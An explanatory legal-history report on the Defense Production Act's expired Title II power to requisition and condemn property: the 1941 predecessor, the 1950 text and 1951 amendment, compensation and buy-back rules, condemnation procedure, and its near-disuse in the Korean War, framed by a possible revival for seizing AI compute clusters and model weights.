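# The Defense Production Act's expired power to requisition and condemn property, and what reviving it for AI computing would involve

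## What requisition and condemnation mean, and where Title II stood in the Act

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 United States law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. For a little under three years, until June 30, 1953, Title II of the Act also let the President take private property, provided the government paid for it. The Act's remaining powers let the government decide whose orders a company fills first, allocate scarce goods to particular users, and pay companies to produce more. None of them lets the President take over a factory, a warehouse of goods or a data center.

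### The seven titles

U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as first enacted, had seven titles, each a separate bundle of powers:

- Title I, priorities and allocations: put defense orders at the head of a company's queue and direct where scarce goods go. In force.
- Title II, authority to requisition: take property for defense and pay for it. Ended June 30, 1953.
- Title III, expansion of productive capacity and supply: lend, guarantee loans and buy, so that industry can produce more. In force.
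- Title IV, price and wage stabilization: set ceilings on prices and hold down pay. Ended April 30, 1953.
- Title V, settlement of labor disputes: bring certain disputes between employers and unions to an end. Ended April 30, 1953.
- Title VI, control of consumer and real estate credit: limit borrowing by households and builders. Ended June 30, 1953.
- Title VII, general provisions: definitions, voluntary agreements among companies, powers to gather information from industry, and the Act's own end date. In force.

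The end dates come from *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro* (2024), testimony to a House subcommittee by an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The reasons Congress let Title II expire are part of the history of 1953.

The three surviving titles are also largely temporary. Most of the Act is subject to a sunset clause, which ends a law's powers on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress moved that date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending bill that became law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The stopgap funding runs out on the same day. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that lawmakers had not yet replaced it and would most likely pass another temporary measure. Such a measure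 would not automatically extend the Act. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four provisions with no end date, including the review of foreign takeovers of American companies.

None of these renewals affects Title II, because a renewal extends only what the Act still contains, and the Act no longer contains a power to take property. Congress formally repealed the four lapsed titles in 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). To revive the power, Congress would therefore have to enact statutory text, not just extend the Act's expiration date.

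A House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 would also rename Title III as Title II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If it passes, "Title II" will refer to a set of loans and purchases unrelated to taking property.

### Four powers and one machine-tool maker

Suppose a company builds milling machines, which cut metal parts to shape. It has promised the forty finished machines in its warehouse to a tractor manufacturer, and its plant makes a few more every week. The Army wants the machines to equip an artillery shell factory.

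With a priority order, the Army remains a customer. It sends the company a contract with a priority rating, and the company, if it can do the work, must accept the contract and perform it ahead of the tractor manufacturer's. The company sells its machines at the contract price and keeps its plant. Nicastro explains that there are two grades of rating. A DX order goes ahead of a DO order, and either goes ahead of an order with no rating. Ratings can also apply further down the supply chain. If the Army has hired a contractor to build the shell factory, the government can give priority to that contractor's own purchase from the toolmaker, even though both are private companies.

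The law gives this power to the President, and a 2012 executive order delegates it to six cabinet secretaries by type of resource (Levin 2025, *Statement of Adam G. Levin*). Agriculture covers food, Energy covers energy, and Commerce covers everything not assigned to another department, which would include milling machines. No judge has to approve an order to a company. A court is likely to hear of one only if the company refuses, since the 1950 Act made willful refusal a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

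The Defense Department routinely places priority orders, about 300,000 a year according to Nicastro. Priority orders can also be large. Levin gives the example of April 2020, when the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

Allocation governs a whole supply of goods rather than a single contract. The government might direct that for the next six months four out of every five new milling machines go to defense plants, regardless of who makes them or who had ordered them. The toolmaker still owns each machine until it sells it, and is paid by the customer, which need not be the government. The Defense Department told Nicastro's office that nobody had invoked this power since 1974, although it remains the legal basis of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. The 1950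 text covered materials and facilities, and the current text also covers services.

An allocation of a facility can come close to a taking. If the government directs the toolmaker's plant to work only on shell-making equipment for a year, the toolmaker still owns the plant but loses most of the choice about how to use it. This differs from requisition because the government acquires neither the plant nor a right to occupy and run it.

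Neither Title I power enables the plant to build a machine it could not otherwise have built, but Title III can. If the company agrees, the government can use Title III to lend the toolmaker money for a second plant, promise to buy the output, or install equipment on the company's floor. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a current example, an October plan to spend up to $150 million on petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries.

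Now suppose the Army asks for the forty machines after the toolmaker has delivered them to the tractor manufacturer, which has installed them and does not want to give them up. A priority order suits this case badly because it is an order to a supplier, and the tractor manufacturer uses milling machines but does not supply them. Allocation lets the government redirect the toolmaker's future output, but does not clearly let it take a machine from another company's factory. The government can pay for new machines under Title III, but they may take a year to arrive.

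Requisition, the power for that situation, means taking property or its use by executive order and settling payment afterwards. The President first had to determine that the property was needed for defense, that the need was immediate and no other source could meet it, and that the government had exhausted every fair means of getting it. The machines then became the government's property, even though their owner had never agreed to sell. The government could also have requisitioned the stock in the toolmaker's warehouse if the toolmaker had refused to deal.

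The President also set the price. An owner who accepted it was paid in full, while one who thought it too low promptly received three quarters of it and could sue for the rest of the property's value. For example, if the President valued the forty machines at $400,000 and the tractor manufacturer rejected that price, the government would pay $300,000. If a court later valued the machines at $460,000, the government would owe another $160,000. The Act did not provide for a hearing before the government took the machines.

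Condemnation is the taking of property through a court proceeding that decides the owner's compensation. The term does not refer to the property's condition. Condemnation is the usual way to acquire land and buildings, so it is the natural way to take the toolmaker's plant, as opposed to its stock. The government files a case naming the property, and the court determines what the owner is due. The government can gain ownership before the court fixes the final sum by filing a declaration of taking, a federal filing, and depositing the estimated compensation. Title II did not originally provide for condemnation. Congress added it by amendment in 1951, and the old listing of the United States Code at Justia, a legal database, accordingly heads the title "Authority to requisition and condemn".

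| Power | Who owns the property afterwards | Who decides | When the owner gets money | Where a court comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I, in force) | The company, until it delivers what it has sold | The President or a delegate | Under the contract, as in any sale | Usually only if the company refuses |
| Allocation (Title I, in force) | The company, until it sells to a permitted customer | The President or a delegate | When customers buy | Usually only if the company refuses |
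| Requisition (Title II, ended 1953) | The government, unless it takes only the use | The President, after the three findings | After the order: the full award, or three quarters of it if the owner objects | Afterwards, if the owner sues for more |
| Condemnation (Title II from 1951, ended 1953) | The government, unless it takes only the use | The executive branch starts the case and the court settles the sum | On the court's award, or earlier from a deposit | From the start |

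After a requisition, the owner must be the one to go to court, and by then has lost the machines and is still owed a quarter of the award. In a condemnation, the government must start the case, and the owner can argue about value from the outset. A declaration of taking makes condemnation more like requisition, because it gives the government the property early, but the government must deposit its estimate of the price to use one.

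### Just compensation, for ownership or for use

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, whether by requisition or condemnation. Courts usually measure just compensation by fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. The 1950 Act set the value of requisitioned property as of the time of requisition, so a later rise or fall in the price of milling machines, for example, did not change what their former owner was owed.

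An ordinary priority order requires no such valuation, because the contract already sets a price. The toolmaker may still be worse off, for instance if the tractor manufacturer switches to another supplier because of the delay. But the toolmaker has made a sale, so its complaint differs in kind from that of an owner whose property the government has taken.

Title II let the President take either the property or just its use, with very different results for the owner. Suppose the government takes the use of the toolmaker's plant for eighteen months. The company still owns the plant, and the natural measure of compensation is what the plant would have rented for. At the end, the company gets the plant back, with any gain or loss in its value. If the government takes title instead, the company receives the plant's full value once and no longer owns it. The 1950 Act softened this a little by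 letting the original owner buy back a plant the government had kept, once defense no longer needed it. The price was the plant's fair value at that point, which might be more or less than the government had paid. The right was weaker for machines and other movable goods, which the government had to offer back only where this was practicable.

The distinction disappears with goods that the Army uses up, such as steel for shells, because the government cannot take only their temporary use. It is sharpest with durable equipment that loses value quickly, since a loan of a few years can consume most of its value.

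### Compute clusters and model weights

A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to train or run models, together with its power and cooling equipment. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files that can be copied. A government might want control of a cluster because it needs computing power for military or intelligence work sooner than anyone can build a new cluster. It might want the weights to use a model that the developer will not supply on acceptable terms, or to keep that model away from an adversary.

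A company that rents out computing time is in much the same position as the toolmaker, because it has a queue of customers that a priority order can rearrange. A company that keeps its whole cluster for its own models looks more like the tractor manufacturer, whose machines are already installed in its factory.

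## The text of the power, from the 1941 requisition law to the 1951 amendment

Congress modeled Title II on a short law that President Franklin Roosevelt approved on October 16, 1941, seven weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. U.S. Congress' *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property* (1941) contains the three findings in almost the same words as the 1950 version. The 1950 version covered more kinds of property and dropped an important exemption, but it gave an objecting owner more money at the start. In July 1951 Congress amended the text again, requiring land and factories to be taken through the courts.

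### The wartime model

Under the 1941 Act the President could requisition military and naval equipment, supplies and munitions, their component parts, and the machinery, tools and materials necessary to make, service or operate them. The Act did not cover land or buildings, so he could have taken a toolmaker's stock of milling machines but not the warehouse that held it. He could also dispose of what he took in whatever way he thought defense required, so he could transfer a machine from one private company to another.

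The President could not use the 1941 Act to requisition firearms that people lawfully kept for protection or sport, or to infringe the right to bear arms. He also could not take machinery or equipment in actual use in an operating factory or business if the business needed it to operate. The tractor manufacturer in the earlier example would therefore have kept its forty installed milling machines, but the toolmaker could have lost the same machines while they were still in its warehouse. Congress amended this part of the law in March 1942, so the exemption may not have lasted the whole war.

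The President set the price, which had to be the property's fair market value at the time of the requisition. An owner who rejected the price received half of it and could sue for more in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, or in a federal district court.

If the government no longer needed property it had kept, the original owner could buy it back at its fair value at that time. By December 31, 1943, the government had to return any property it still had to any original owner willing to pay, even if it still needed the property. The President had to report to Congress on his use of the Act at least every six months. Section 201 of the 1950 Act set no deadline for returns and did not require reports.

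The 1941 power was due to end on June 30, 1943, but Congress extended it in each of the next three years. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*, it ended on June 30, 1946, and the deadline for returning property moved to the end of that year. A narrower law of October 10, 1940, also ended on June 30, 1946. It had let the President requisition military and naval materials whose export the government had banned or restricted. The title "Power to requisition" in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 only amended the 1941 Act. A different title authorized the government to acquire property for war purposes until December 28, 1945.

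The two requisition laws had lapsed more than four years before Title II replaced them in September 1950, the third month of the Korean War.

### What the President could take in 1950

Section 201(a), as Congress enacted it, covered equipment, supplies and their component parts, as well as the "materials or facilities" necessary to manufacture, service or operate them.

Three changes from the 1941 law greatly widened what this list covered. Congress dropped the words "military or naval", so an ordinary truck or milling machine qualified if it was needed for defense. It replaced "machinery" and "tools" with "facilities", which covered whole factories. It also left out the protection for machinery in use, so in 1950 the President could take the milling machines off the tractor manufacturer's production line.

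The 1950 Act also let the President requisition the use of property instead of the property itself. The 1941 Act had authorized him to requisition "such property", with no mention of a temporary taking, and the 1950 Act added "or the use thereof".

Section 702 defined two of the key words, for Title II and for the rest of the Act:

- "Materials" included "raw materials, articles, commodities, products, supplies, components, technical information, and processes".
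- "Facilities" did not include "farms, churches or other places of worship, or private dwelling houses".

The definition of "materials" lists things the word includes, so it leaves room for others. The definition of "facilities" lists only exclusions, so the word otherwise keeps its ordinary meaning, which certainly covers a factory. Congress did not separately define "equipment."

The most surprising item is technical information. Read literally, the definition let the President requisition the toolmaker's engineering drawings, or a process for hardening steel, if they were necessary to make something that defense needed. It is unclear how this would have worked, because the toolmaker's engineers would still know how to build the machine after the government took the drawings, and a copy might serve the Army as well as the original. Perhaps the President would have taken only the use of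 the drawings and let the company keep using them too. The definition also governed Title I, where technical information fits more easily, so Congress may not have had requisition in mind when it wrote the list.

In the Defense Production Act, "national defense" meant the work of the military and of the Atomic Energy Commission, plus that of any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". The definition also covered operations under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949, through which the United States armed its allies. Requisitioning machines to make shells for a European army could therefore have qualified as national defense.

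These definitions did not change while Title II was in force. The U.S. Code lists the sections that each amending act changed, and section 702 is not in the lists for 1951 and 1952. Congress amended it in an act of June 30, 1953, the day Title II ended.

### The three findings

Each of the three findings had more in it than a short summary suggests.

The President had to find that national defense needed the *use* of the property, but he could then take either the use or the property itself. Section 201 did not require him to take only the use. If the Army needed a plant for eighteen months, the text still allowed him to take ownership of it, though ownership would cost more.

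The need also had to be "immediate and impending" and allow no time for delay or for "resort to any other source of supply". These were separate conditions. The President could not properly have made this finding about the tractor manufacturer's milling machines if a dealer two states away had forty suitable ones for sale, however urgently the Army wanted them. Nor could he have made it if nobody else had any but the Army could wait a year for new ones.

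Last, he had to find that he had exhausted all other means of obtaining the use of the property "upon fair and reasonable terms". In practice, this meant the government had to try to buy or rent first. The condition about terms kept an owner from blocking a requisition by naming an absurd price. If the machines were worth $10,000 each and the tractor manufacturer asked for $30,000, the government could refuse that price and still requisition them. The phrase "all other means" is broad enough to include the Act's own Title I, which would have required the President to try a priority order or an allocation before requisitioning, but the text does not settle the question.

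The findings limited the President less than they might have, because he made them. Section 201 applied "whenever the President determines" that the conditions held. He did not have to publish his findings, give the owner notice or hear evidence. Congress did require publication in section 102 of the same Act, on hoarding, which made him print every list of scarce materials in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Section 703 also let him delegate any power in the Act to any officer or agency and allow them to delegate it further, so an official well below the cabinet could in principle have made the findings.

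Even if the finding behind a requisition was wrong, Section 201 let the owner sue only for more money. Section 706 gave the district courts jurisdiction over civil actions to enjoin violations of the Act, so an owner might have argued that a requisition without real grounds was such a violation.

Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company's 1952 *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* helps to show what was at stake in that choice. Several steel makers submitted it to the Supreme Court after the government had seized their mills. They argued that an owner could claim compensation if an official acted under a statute but departed from its procedure in some incidental way. If the official had no authority at all, they argued, the taking was not the government's act, and the owner's remedy was an injunction rather than compensation. The companies wanted an injunction, so they had reason to draw the line sharply.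 On their account, a late valuation would have left the owner with a claim for compensation. A requisition with no findings at all looks more like a taking without authority, and a careless finding about other sources of supply falls somewhere in between.

### Setting the price and paying it

After a requisition, the President had to determine the compensation "promptly", but Congress did not specify a number of days. Compensation was based on the property's value on the date of the requisition, as it had been under the 1941 law.

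The 1941 Act measured compensation by fair market value, while the 1950 Act referred to the just compensation clause of the Fifth Amendment. The two standards usually give the same amount, but the 1950 wording left the courts to decide when they do not. The way courts value seized property would largely determine what a modern owner is paid.

Congress raised the advance payment from 50 percent of the government's valuation in 1941 to 75 percent in 1950. For the forty milling machines that the President valued at $400,000, an owner who rejected that figure would have received $200,000 under the 1941 rule and $300,000 under the 1950 rule. The change was evidently meant to reduce the pressure on owners to accept the government's offer, since a manufacturer that has lost its machines needs cash to replace them. Some pressure remained, because an owner who objected still went without $100,000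 of the government's own estimate until the lawsuit ended. Section 201 did not mention interest on the balance.

An owner who objected also risked receiving less in total than the President's figure, because it could recover only the difference between the first payment and what a court found to be just compensation. If the court had valued the machines at $350,000, the owner would have received another $50,000 and ended up with less than the $400,000 it had refused. If the court had valued them at under $300,000, the owner would have recovered nothing more, though section 201 had no provision for making it pay anything back.

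An owner had three years from the date of the President's award to sue in the Court of Claims or any federal district court. The district courts could hear these cases even when the claim exceeded $10,000, so an owner with a large claim could sue close to home. In 1941 Congress had lifted the $10,000 limit only for disputes over the price of returned property.

Section 706 also preserved the right to sue after any title ended, over rights that had arisen while the title was in force. An owner whose goods the government requisitioned in June 1953, in the last weeks of Title II, could still have sued in 1955.

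### Getting the property back

The Act's two buy-back rules treated real property, meaning land and buildings, better than personal property, which is everything movable.

An owner could buy back real property at its fair value once the President decided that it was no longer needed for defense. If the owner and the government could not agree on the value, three appraisers set it. The President chose one, the owner chose another, and those two chose the third. The government and the owner split the cost of the appraisal.

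This gave the owner a better procedure for buying a factory back than for being paid for it. The President alone set the price when the government took the plant, and the owner had to sue to change it, but the owner had one of three voices in setting the price when the government gave the plant up. The right covered only property that the government had retained, so it did not help an owner whose plant the government had already passed to somebody else. The President also decided when the need had ended. Without a final date like the one in the 1941 Act, he could put off that decision for as long as he could plausibly say the need continued.

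The President could dispose of machines and other movable goods on whatever terms he thought appropriate. He had to give the former owner a chance to reacquire them only "to the extent feasible and practicable", and he determined the fair value himself, without a panel of appraisers.

The former owner had some protection against a cheap private sale. Suppose the government no longer needed one of the milling machines, which the President valued at $7,000, and was ready to accept a dealer's offer of $5,500. The former owner could then buy it for $5,500. This protection did not apply to a public sale if the government gave the owner reasonable notice, since the owner could bid like anyone else.

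The rule did not cover anything worth less than $1,000, or fungible goods, which are goods whose units are interchangeable, such as steel bars of a standard grade. A manufacturer that lost a thousand tons of steel had no claim to be offered the same steel back. This is reasonable enough, because it could use the compensation to buy other steel if any was available.

### If the owner refused

The criminal penalty in section 103 applied only to violations of "this title", meaning Title I. It therefore covered a toolmaker that refused a priority order, but not one that locked its warehouse and turned away the Army trucks sent to collect requisitioned goods.

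Congress attached no penalty to section 201. Sections 705 and 706, which dealt with information and enforcement across the whole Act, did not make it a crime to refuse a requisition. Some other parts of the Act had their own penalties. Breaking the rules on consumer and real estate credit, for example, could bring a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. The 1941 Act had no penalty for any violation.

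The government had other means of getting the machines. Under section 706 the President could ask a court to order compliance from anyone violating the Act or about to violate it, and the government did not have to post a bond. If the toolmaker disobeyed the order, it would have risked punishment for contempt of court. The government might also have sent people directly to collect the machines, since a requisition needed no court approval. Section 201 did not specify how officials were to take possession or what they could do if someone blocked them.

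An owner was in more danger of prosecution if it hid what it had. Section 705 let the President demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to administer the Act, which would have included finding out how many machines a company held and what they were worth. Anyone who willfully refused faced a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress required a competent authority to define the scope of an inquiry before it began, and required the government to be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already had adequate data.

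Section 707 protected companies that cooperated. If the toolmaker handed over forty machines it had promised to a customer, the customer could not recover damages for the failure to deliver, even if a court later held the requisition order invalid. Without this protection, a careful company might have resisted a doubtful order to avoid liability to its customers. The rule usually made it cheapest to hand over the goods and argue about the price.

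### The amendment of July 31, 1951

The original text of section 201 was in force for less than eleven months. In the summer of 1951 Congress extended and revised the whole Act. A committee of members from both chambers issued its report on the final bill, House of Representatives' *Defense production act amendments of 1951* (1951), on July 27, and President Harry Truman signed the bill four days later. In his signing statement, at the Truman Library (1951), he said he signed "reluctantly" and complained that the new law did not give families enough protection against inflation.

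The bill renamed Title II "Authority to requisition and condemn" and amended section 201. ChanRobles' *Title II — Authority to Requisition and Condemn*, a legal website's copy of the old code entry, lists no later amendment, so the 1951 version applied for the remaining 23 months, until the section expired in 1953.

Youngstown Sheet and Tube Company and the other steel makers told the Supreme Court that, under the amended law, the government could requisition personal property only after valuing it and tendering payment. They said the government could take real property only through condemnation proceedings in court.

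The 1951 amendment greatly changed how the government could take real property. In 1950 the President could have requisitioned the toolmaker's plant by order. If the company objected to his valuation, he could have paid three quarters of it and left the company to sue for more. After July 1951 he had to go to court to take the plant, though he could still requisition the loose machines in the warehouse. Equipment such as a forging press set in a concrete foundation is harder to classify, because a court might treat it as part of the building.

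How much changed for personal property is less certain. The 1950 text already allowed a requisition only "upon the payment of just compensation" and already required a prompt valuation. Read strictly, those words could mean that the government had to pay before taking the property. But the same text had the President value property as of the time he requisitioned it, which fits just as well with taking the goods first and setting the price later. The companies were arguing that Congress had taken great care to protect owners, so they had an interest in describing the rule as strictly as possible.

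The brief also explains the amendment by arguing that money can never really replace a business the government has taken, so courts insist that an owner have a full opportunity to question whether a taking is legal. The companies quoted *Catlin v. United States*, a 1945 decision in which the Supreme Court read the federal condemnation law to preserve that opportunity, because the opposite reading would have raised serious doubts about whether the law was valid. The same concern, they wrote, had "doubtless" led Congress to write the rules in Title II. The word "doubtless" shows that this was an inference, but it is a believable one, because a court case lets the owner go before a judge before the government takes possession, and the 1950 version did not. Congress may also have simply seen no reason for Title II to bypass the government's established way of taking land quickly through the courts.

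### Taking a plant through the courts

That established way was the Declaration of Taking Act, which U.S. Congress passed on February 26, 1931. It was a law about building sites, and its purpose was to let construction start before the argument over value had ended. It applied to any federal condemnation of land outside the District of Columbia, so it was available for land that the government condemned for defense. A taking of the toolmaker's plant would have gone roughly like this:

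1. The government tries to buy the plant. The 1931 Act does not require an offer, but an agreed sale saves both sides a lawsuit.
2. If that fails, the government files a petition in federal court to condemn the property.
3. With the petition, or at any time before judgment, it files a declaration of taking, signed by the official with legal authority to acquire the land. The declaration has to identify that authority and the public use, describe the land, specify the interest the government is taking, include a plan, and give an estimate of just compensation.
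4. The government deposits the estimated sum with the court. At that moment it becomes the owner, and the company acquires a right to be paid. The company can ask the court to release the deposit straight away.
5. The judge decides when, and on what terms, the company must hand over possession.
6. The court determines what the plant was worth on the date of taking, and the government pays any shortfall with interest at 6 percent a year.

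The government could also use this procedure to take property temporarily, by declaring an interest smaller than full ownership. An appeal did not delay the transfer of title.

A declaration of taking paid the owner differently from a requisition. Suppose the government estimated the plant's value at $4 million and, two years later, a court set it at $4.6 million. Under the 1950 requisition rule, the owner would have received $3 million while it fought for the other $1.6 million. With a declaration of taking, the government would have deposited the full $4 million in court on the first day. The judgment would have added $600,000, plus $72,000 in interest for the two years.

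This faster procedure was riskier for the government because, once it had filed the declaration and made the deposit, it had to pay the final award, however far that exceeded its estimate. The 1931 Act therefore barred an agency from using the procedure unless its head believed that the award would probably stay within any limit Congress had set on the price.

A wartime case under a different statute gives some idea of how fast condemnation could be. On June 29, 1942, the government filed to condemn a Puerto Rican electricity company, submitting the declaration, the deposit and a proposed order for possession with its petition. The district court gave judgment on July 10 and authorized the government to take possession from July 20, three weeks after the filing. But the appeals court, in an opinion by Magruder, set the judgment aside (*Puerto Rico Ry. Light & Power Co. v. United States*).

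Three weeks is quick for a lawsuit, but in the 1952 steel dispute the Truman administration came to see it as slow because it believed it needed the plants immediately.

The table shows the rules as Congress first passed them in 1941 and 1950, and as it amended them in 1951. The 1951 entries rely on the steel companies' description and, for land, the Declaration of Taking Act.

| | 1941 Act | Title II, September 1950 | Title II, after July 31, 1951 |
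|---|---|---|---|
| Movable goods | Requisition, but not of machinery that a business was using and needed | Requisition, with no exemption for machinery in use | Requisition, after the government had valued the goods and tendered payment |
| Land and factories | Not covered | Requisition, but not of farms, places of worship or private homes | Condemnation in court |
| First payment to an owner who disputed the price | 50 percent of the President's figure | 75 percent of the President's figure | For land, the government's full estimate, deposited in court with a declaration of taking |
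| How a court came to set the final sum | The owner sued | The owner sued, within three years | For land, in the case the government had started |
| End of the rules | June 30, 1946, after three extensions | July 31, 1951, when Congress amended them | June 30, 1953 |

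## How Title II was used during the Korean War

President Truman delegated the requisition power on September 9, 1950, the day after he signed the Act, but there is little sign that his officials ever used it. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's history of the Act for the US Army Heritage and Education Center, covers the Korean War mobilization in some detail but names no requisitions. Agency records may contain smaller takings that general histories left out, so the number is uncertain. The government mostly relied on priority orders, allocations, loans and purchases.

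### Who could requisition what

In *Executive Order 10161* (Truman Library), Truman divided the requisition power by type of property among four officials, who also received the Title I powers over those goods. One official could therefore decide whether to give an order priority, allocate the goods or take them.

Some of the divisions of requisitioning authority between departments were odd. Cotton, wool and tobacco counted as food until they lost their identity as farm products, so Agriculture could have requisitioned raw cotton for uniforms, but Commerce would have had to requisition the cloth. Commerce also had authority over milling machines.

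The Defense Department received no requisition power. If the Army had wanted the tractor manufacturer's forty installed machines in October 1950, it would have had to persuade Commerce to take them. Commerce would have made the three findings, issued the order and set the price. If the Army and another department had disagreed, the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, a body that advised the President on mobilization, could have settled the dispute. Commerce would also have decided when the machines were no longer needed for defense, and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, would then have returned or sold them.

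A likely reason for this arrangement is that the Army was the customer, and a customer that can take what it wants has less reason to bargain patiently or to care how the tractor manufacturer will manage without its machines. Truman required Commerce to weigh civilian as well as military needs when it used its Title I powers. He did not repeat this requirement for requisitions, but the same officials would have had the same information.

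After China entered the war in late November 1950, Truman centralized the mobilization. His order of January 3, 1951, *Establishing the Defense Production Administration* (Truman Library), moved most of the requisition power to a new Defense Production Administrator, who answered to the Director of Defense Mobilization. But until further orders, the Administrator had to arrange for the original officials to keep doing the work.

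| Property | Who could requisition it from September 1950 | After the January 1951 order |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum, gas, coal and electric power | Secretary of the Interior | Defense Production Administrator, acting through Interior |
| Food, and the domestic distribution of farm equipment and commercial fertilizer | Secretary of Agriculture | Agriculture, except for food set aside for industry |
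| Domestic transport, storage and port facilities | One commissioner of the Interstate Commerce Commission | Defense Production Administrator, acting through the commissioner |
| Everything else, including air transport and ocean shipping | Secretary of Commerce | Defense Production Administrator, acting through Commerce |

Truman gave these officials very little procedure to follow. The requisitioning part of his September order is two paragraphs long and does not cover how to record the findings, notify an owner or value the goods. The January order added nothing on these points. The officials could have issued their own requisition rules, but it is unclear whether any did. An official without such rules would have had to work from the text of section 201.

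The delegations of Title II authority ended when Title II expired. *Executive Order 10467* (Eisenhower, 1953), issued on June 30, 1953, kept existing delegations in force only for functions that Congress had continued, which did not include those under Title II.

### Condemnation after July 1951

Congress added condemnation to Title II almost eleven months after the September order, in which Truman had delegated "the functions conferred upon the President by Title II". A court could have read those words to include functions that Congress added later, or only those in Title II when he signed. A declaration of taking had to identify the signing official's authority, so a careful government lawyer would have wanted a new order from the President before filing one.

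A case from the second half of 1951 suggests that such caution was justified. The General Services Administration sued for the use of a property in Washington, D.C., until June 30, 1952, with an option to extend yearly until 1956. It sued under a 1929 law for the capital, not under Title II. Under that law, the government could get the property early by filing a declaration of taking. It did not file one, but argued that it was entitled to immediate possession anyway.

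In *United States v. Parcel of Land With Improvements Thereon* (Morris, 1951), the judge refused to allow early possession. He listed laws in which Congress had expressly provided for it, and concluded that he could not infer the same right where Congress had not granted it. In his view, the power to take property "lies dormant until legislative action" sets out when and how the government may use it. He would probably also have refused an agency that sought early possession of a factory under Title II without the declaration and the deposit.

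The laws on Morris's list also help explain why the government would rarely condemn property under Title II. One of them let the Secretary of War acquire land for national defense, and another covered certain property taken under the Atomic Energy Act. If the military needed land in 1951, it could use older powers that already allowed it to take possession quickly. Title II would have been most useful when the government wanted a working factory and no other law clearly applied.

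A condemned factory, however, needs someone to run it. According to Bell, Congress used the 1951 renewal to prevent the government from building and operating defense plants. If so, the same law that let the government condemn a plant made it harder to do anything with it except hand it to a private contractor.

The Defense Department was nevertheless preparing for takeovers, and by November 1951 it had a draft manual on seizing and operating private facilities. The manual is weak evidence about Title II, because the department did not hold the requisition power and the manual would be equally useful if the President seized plants under some other law. The draft also does not show that the department had a particular plant in mind.

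### How much the silence proves

Bell does not mention requisitions, which is some evidence that there were few. He drew on reports of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, the House-Senate committee that oversaw the Act, and he discusses shortages of individual metals, so he would probably have mentioned a large program of takings. But he could easily have left out the requisition of one dealer's nickel. He was also not looking closely at Title II, since he dates its loss to the 1955 renewal instead of 1953.

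Disputed requisitions should also have left court cases, though owners who accepted the government's price would not have sued. These cases could take a very long time. In an opinion reported in 1953, Chief Judge Jones of the Court of Claims was still dealing with scrap and scrap-processing machinery that the government had requisitioned in March 1943 under the 1941 Act. The government had offered $9,113.45, and the owner wanted $47,011.88. At that pace, a court might not have decided a dispute over a 1952 taking until the early 1960s.

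Congress had also made the power harder to trace by dropping the 1941 Act's reporting duty. A reliable count would have to come from several sets of records:

- the Joint Committee's hearings, reports and prints, which The Online Books Page's *More about United States Congress Joint Committee on Defense Production* catalogs
- the quarterly reports of the Office of Defense Mobilization
- the historical reports of the National Production Authority, which dealt with industrial shortages
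- the notices that agencies printed in the *Federal Register*

Zero is a plausible total, but the silence of a general history cannot establish it.

### Why the mobilization relied on other powers

The Truman administration did not want to move the whole economy onto a war footing. According to Bell, Charles E. Wilson, the General Electric president whom Truman put in charge of the Office of Defense Mobilization, tried to add defense production on top of civilian production. Planners wanted to build new defense plants without disabling the factories that made cars, refrigerators and televisions. Wilson told the public that industry would make more cars in 1951 than it had in 1948. Taking machines from a working tractor factory would have directly contradicted this policy.

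*Industrial Mobilization* (Vawter, 1983), a study published by the National Defense University, explains that the government also feared a Soviet atomic attack by 1954 and wanted the country ready for a full-scale war by then. This required reserve factories, stockpiles and more basic industry, as well as supplies for Korea. A requisition moves existing property from one user to another, so it does not increase the number of machines in the country.

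Machine tools are the best test of this explanation, because they were scarce and were the kind of property Title II covered. By the summer of 1951, according to Bell, the backlog of orders had reached 22 months. A company that ordered a milling machine that July could expect it around May 1953, a few weeks before Title II expired. A priority order could move a defense plant up the queue, but it helped less if other defense plants were ahead of it. Requisitioning the tractor manufacturer's installed machines could have put them in the shell factory within weeks.

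So there was a case for requisition on paper, but most of the tools left over from the Second World War could not make parts for jet engines and guided missiles. The government would have had to find owners of newer machines, some of whom were presumably making defense goods already. Toolmakers were also unhappy with the government's price ceilings and resisted expanding their output. Requisitioning their finished stock would have given them even less reason to build more. Bell credits order pooling, a way of grouping orders for tools, with easing the shortage, though the shortage lasted through the whole buildup.

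For metals, allocation was a better tool than requisition. Wilson's office revived the Controlled Materials Plan from the Second World War and used it to distribute steel, aluminum and copper to military suppliers. Civilian manufacturers at first had to compete for whatever was left, and many could not get enough, so Wilson extended the plan to them. By controlling three metals, his office could influence the output of every factory that used them. Requisition would have required officials to make findings, set a value and find money for each owner's stock, then repeat the process for the next month's steel. Under allocation, permitted customers paid the mills for the metal.

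The three findings would have been hard to make in many cases. When tungsten for armor-piercing ammunition ran short, the government drew on its own stockpile, from which it released about $60 million of materials during the war. While the stockpile still held enough tungsten, an official could hardly have found that a private dealer was the only source. After the 1951 renewal, the administration also delayed some production schedules, in a few cases into 1955, to protect the civilian economy and speed up the most critical items. Officials would have struggled to claim an immediate need for the delayed items.

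Price ceilings also reduced the need to requisition. In wartime, an owner who refuses to sell on fair terms is often waiting for a higher price. From early 1951 the government controlled prices under Title IV, so dealers had less to gain by waiting. The government could still requisition property from a dealer who refused to sell at the ceiling price.

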